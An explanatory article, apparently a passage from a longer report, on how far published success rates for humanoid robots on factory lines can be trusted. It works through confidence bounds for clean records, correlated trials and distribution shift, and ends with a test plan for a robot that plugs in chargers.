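AgiBot had already broadcast an eight-hour run from the same factory in April 2026, and the published success rates for that deployment differ. CnTechPost's headline was *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026). The Financial Daily reports a success rate above 99.5% with "no major failure", and a company release carried by AAP gives more than 99.9% in continuous operation, with "minimal human intervention" and less than 4% of time lost to stoppages. The robots handled more than 2,000 tasks during the run, so a 99.5% success rate would allow about ten failures. These figures may all be accurate if each source counted something different, such as dropped tablets, retries or stoppages that needed a person.

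In May 2026, Figure broadcast its robots sorting packages. The company planned to run them for eight hours but kept going after "zero failures", according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Human Progress reports that after 200 hours, the robots had processed nearly 250,000 packages without a hardware failure. Robots can still make mistakes when their hardware works, such as putting a package down the wrong way. Outside experts consulted by Business Insider saw pauses and occasional errors, according to a summary by goargulaainews (2026).

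Extending a run because it is going well also makes the record look better than a run of fixed length would, as does publishing only the best run. A live broadcast avoids both problems if the company announces in advance how long it will last and what it will count.

Research papers have similar gaps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on. Nearly all state a criterion for success, but the criteria differ, so two rates for nominally the same task usually can't be compared.

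### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

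After 15 trials without a failure, a robot's true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 18%. A robot that fails almost once in five attempts could therefore get a perfect score in a typical laboratory test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a slightly stricter two-sided interval and gives 83.2% as the lowest plausible success rate after 20 trials without a failure. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 72% after ten.

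A similar calculation works when there are some failures. The table gives results for the runs with usable counts and for an October 2026 test in which two robots packed phones using a policy learned from the pooled experience of 96 other robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) reports two failures in 120 attempts in that test.

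| Record | Failures | Attempts | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short laboratory test | 0 | 15 | 18% |
| Phone packing | 2 | 120 | 5.2% |
| Dyna's napkins | about 4 | 700 | 1.3% |
| AgiBot, if the rate is per tablet | about 2 | 17,625 | 0.036% |
| AgiBot, if the rate is per task | about 6 | 64,828 | 0.018% |

Phone packing and the tablet line may have had the same number of failures, but the tablet line's plausible failure rate is over a hundred times lower. The broadcast is strong evidence that the line beat Humanoid's target of a 99.9% success rate that week. At 99.9%, the robots would have failed about 18 times in 17,625 attempts, and the chance of two or fewer failures would have been around four in a million. The true success rate could still be as low as 99.96%, so the broadcast doesn't establish 99.99%. A robot would need about 3,000 attempts without a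 failure to demonstrate 99.9%, and about 30,000 to demonstrate 99.99%.

All these figures assume independent attempts, and *Physical AI* cautions that trials may be correlated if they share a setup or run continuously. Eight robots working for six days make 48 robot-days of about 367 tablets each. Suppose that whenever a robot failed once, perhaps because its camera had slipped, its chance of failing on every other tablet that day rose to 1%. The outcomes would then have a correlation of about 0.01, and the standard correction for clustered data divides the number of attempts by

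$$1 + (367 - 1) \times 0.01 \approx 4.7$$

The 17,625 tablets would carry about as much information as 3,800 independent ones, which is still a lot but not enough to support such a low limit on the failure rate.

A narrow interval also applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's success rate over a particular distribution of environments. If next week's tablet has a thicker case, the robot has no trials with it, however many it has with the old one. The strength of a claim about unfamiliar connectors depends on how many different connectors the team tried. A robot that succeeds with all 15 randomly chosen connectors may still fail with up to 18% of the others, even if it inserted each of the 15 a thousand times.

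Comparing two policies takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same method, telling 99.8% from 99.9% takes about 23,500 trials each, or nearly eight days per policy at 3,000 insertions a day. A factory is therefore one of the few places where anyone can measure such a small difference directly.

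### When a narrow robot is the right tool

Overfitting does little harm if the robot never meets unfamiliar conditions. A factory can put a hood over the workstation to keep the light constant, hold the socket in a fixture and supply only one type of plug. Engineers can then test the whole range of conditions that the robot will meet, which is impossible for homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%. The improvement was large, but a 56% success rate would be useless on a production line. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with tablets, but the gap gives an idea of how much controlled surroundings help.

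However, a learned policy may be unnecessary if everything can be fixed in place. AgiBot concedes that traditional automation remains highly effective for fixed, fast and standardised processes. A specialised learned policy fits best where parts and positions vary too much for a stored path, but within limits that engineers can specify and check.

It also helps if the robot stops when it leaves those limits. Suppose the charger robot attempts 3,000 insertions a day and three would fail. A monitor that stops the robot before nine out of ten failures, and needlessly once in a thousand attempts, would cause about six stops a day but reduce bad insertions to about one every three days. The monitor is clearly worthwhile if a stop takes half a minute and a bad insertion ruins a product.

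The policy may not reliably detect when it should stop, since many policies smoothly continued the familiar task when the object or instruction changed. Separate checks before the policy takes control are safer. A scanner can read the part number, a light sensor can detect a failed lamp, and a camera can measure whether the socket is within the tested range.

### Why the conditions don't stay fixed

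The 60 problems at Longcheer arose in a factory that had every reason to keep conditions constant. Products also change, and in November 2026 AgiBot agreed to put dozens of the same robots on smartphone test lines at Lens Technology, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). At BMW, Figure's earlier robot loaded sheet metal, while its next robot was assigned to sequence parts, according to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026). The hardware, the control model and the job were all different, so the earlier robot's 90,000 loaded parts are weak evidence of how well the new one will do.

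Setting up a specialist for a new job takes time. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Shanghai Observer that these robots can't yet see a job and know how to do it, and that each process needs its own training. The first workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). AgiBot says retraining for a product change on an existing line takes no more than four hours. Four hours would be 36% of an eleven-hour working day if the product changed daily, but 6% of a six-day week if it changed weekly. The factory could also retrain overnight.

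Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, relays AgiBot's argument that RL can reduce this cost. The company says that conventional precision manufacturing needs complex fixtures, long tuning and expensive reconfiguration, whereas its RL system can learn a new skill within tens of minutes. Even if it can, showing that the new policy is reliable takes longer than training it, because the old policy's record doesn't carry over. At the 310 units an hour that LeiTech reports for the tablet line, the 3,000 attempts without a failure needed to demonstrate 99.9% reliability would take almost ten hours. The line can keep producing meanwhile, but somebody has to watch it more closely. A factory that changed products every day would hardly ever have a policy with a proven record.

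The case for a narrow policy is weaker still when the robot shares its space with people. A fence would keep them out of its camera images, but much of the appeal of a robot like the G2 is that it can take a place in a line built for people. Safe stops are also more disruptive on such a line. Li points out that dozens of people work before and after the robots, and all of them wait when a robot stops.

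A policy specialised for one task therefore makes most sense for products made in long runs, at a workstation that can detect changes to itself. For small batches, broader training is likely to be worthwhile even if it makes the robot somewhat slower on each product.

### A test plan for a specialist

A team that wants to know where its charger robot stops working has to change the conditions itself. Before the first test, it should write down what counts as a success. The criteria in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), for example, include a gear that sits stably after the gripper lets go, judged from the final scene and the video. For a charger robot, success could mean that the charger draws current after the robot releases it. An electrical reading isn't subject to the same errors as a reward model that scores camera images.

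The log should record the type of each failure, because a safe stop, a jam, the wrong socket and a damaged plug have very different consequences. It should also record each human intervention, along with the time taken and the peak force. If the reward comes from a learned model, the team should run CriticHack's check for overrated failures before training begins.

The first tests change one thing at a time, so that the cause of any drop is clear.

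| What changes | Example conditions | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The usual socket, over a full shift | Failure rate, drift in time and force |
| Position | Socket moved by 5, 10, 20 and 50 mm, then rotated | Where success begins to fall |
| Object | Chargers and sockets from other makers, a plug that doesn't fit | Whether the robot forces the wrong plug |
| Instruction | Same request in other words, another socket, a change partway through | Whether it repeats the trained insertion |
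| Lighting | One lamp off, sunlight from the side, glare on the socket | Missed sockets, needless stops |
| Hardware | Worn gripper pads, another arm of the same model, commands scaled by 0.9 and 1.1 | Slips, higher force |

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts to draw conclusions about a single task. When the success rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 30 percentage points either way with ten attempts and about 10 with 100. A hundred attempts are enough to find large weaknesses, but far too few to verify a 99.9% success rate under every condition. If a test is going badly, a sequential method can end it early without inflating the error rate, as long as the team fixes the stopping rule in advance. *Physical AI* cites one such method that saved up to 32% of trials.

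The team should run the same tests on the starting policy, interleaving its runs with those of the trained policy, as Humanoid did. Ideally, the team should also test an imitation policy trained on the same range of conditions. These comparisons separate the effects of RL from those of narrow data.

After that, the team should combine the changes. If the success rate is 95% under each of the five changes alone and their effects multiply, it will be about 77% under all five together. A much lower rate would mean that some changes make the effects of others worse. For example, the robot may find a moved socket in good light and the usual socket in poor light, but not a moved socket in poor light. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, so it's quicker to pick one at random for each attempt and then look more closely at the combinations that fail.

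Each saved version of the policy, or checkpoint, needs to be tested on old skills, such as opening a drawer. Twenty attempts per skill are enough for a rough screen. Suppose a skill normally succeeds 90% of the time and the team investigates whenever 14 or fewer attempts succeed. This rule would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. It would catch a drop to 50% about 98% of the time, but a drop to 80% only about 20% of the time. The version chosen for the factory should therefore be tested with the full 100 attempts per skill, with each skill's result reported separately.

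The team can then use the results to set limits for the workstation's checks. If the robot is reliable with the socket up to 10 mm out of place but unreliable at 20 mm, the camera check should stop it beyond 10 mm until it has had more training. Once the team adds the failed conditions to the training data, testing on them no longer shows how the robot copes with anything new. The team should therefore keep a few connectors and lighting setups out of training and use them only for the final test.
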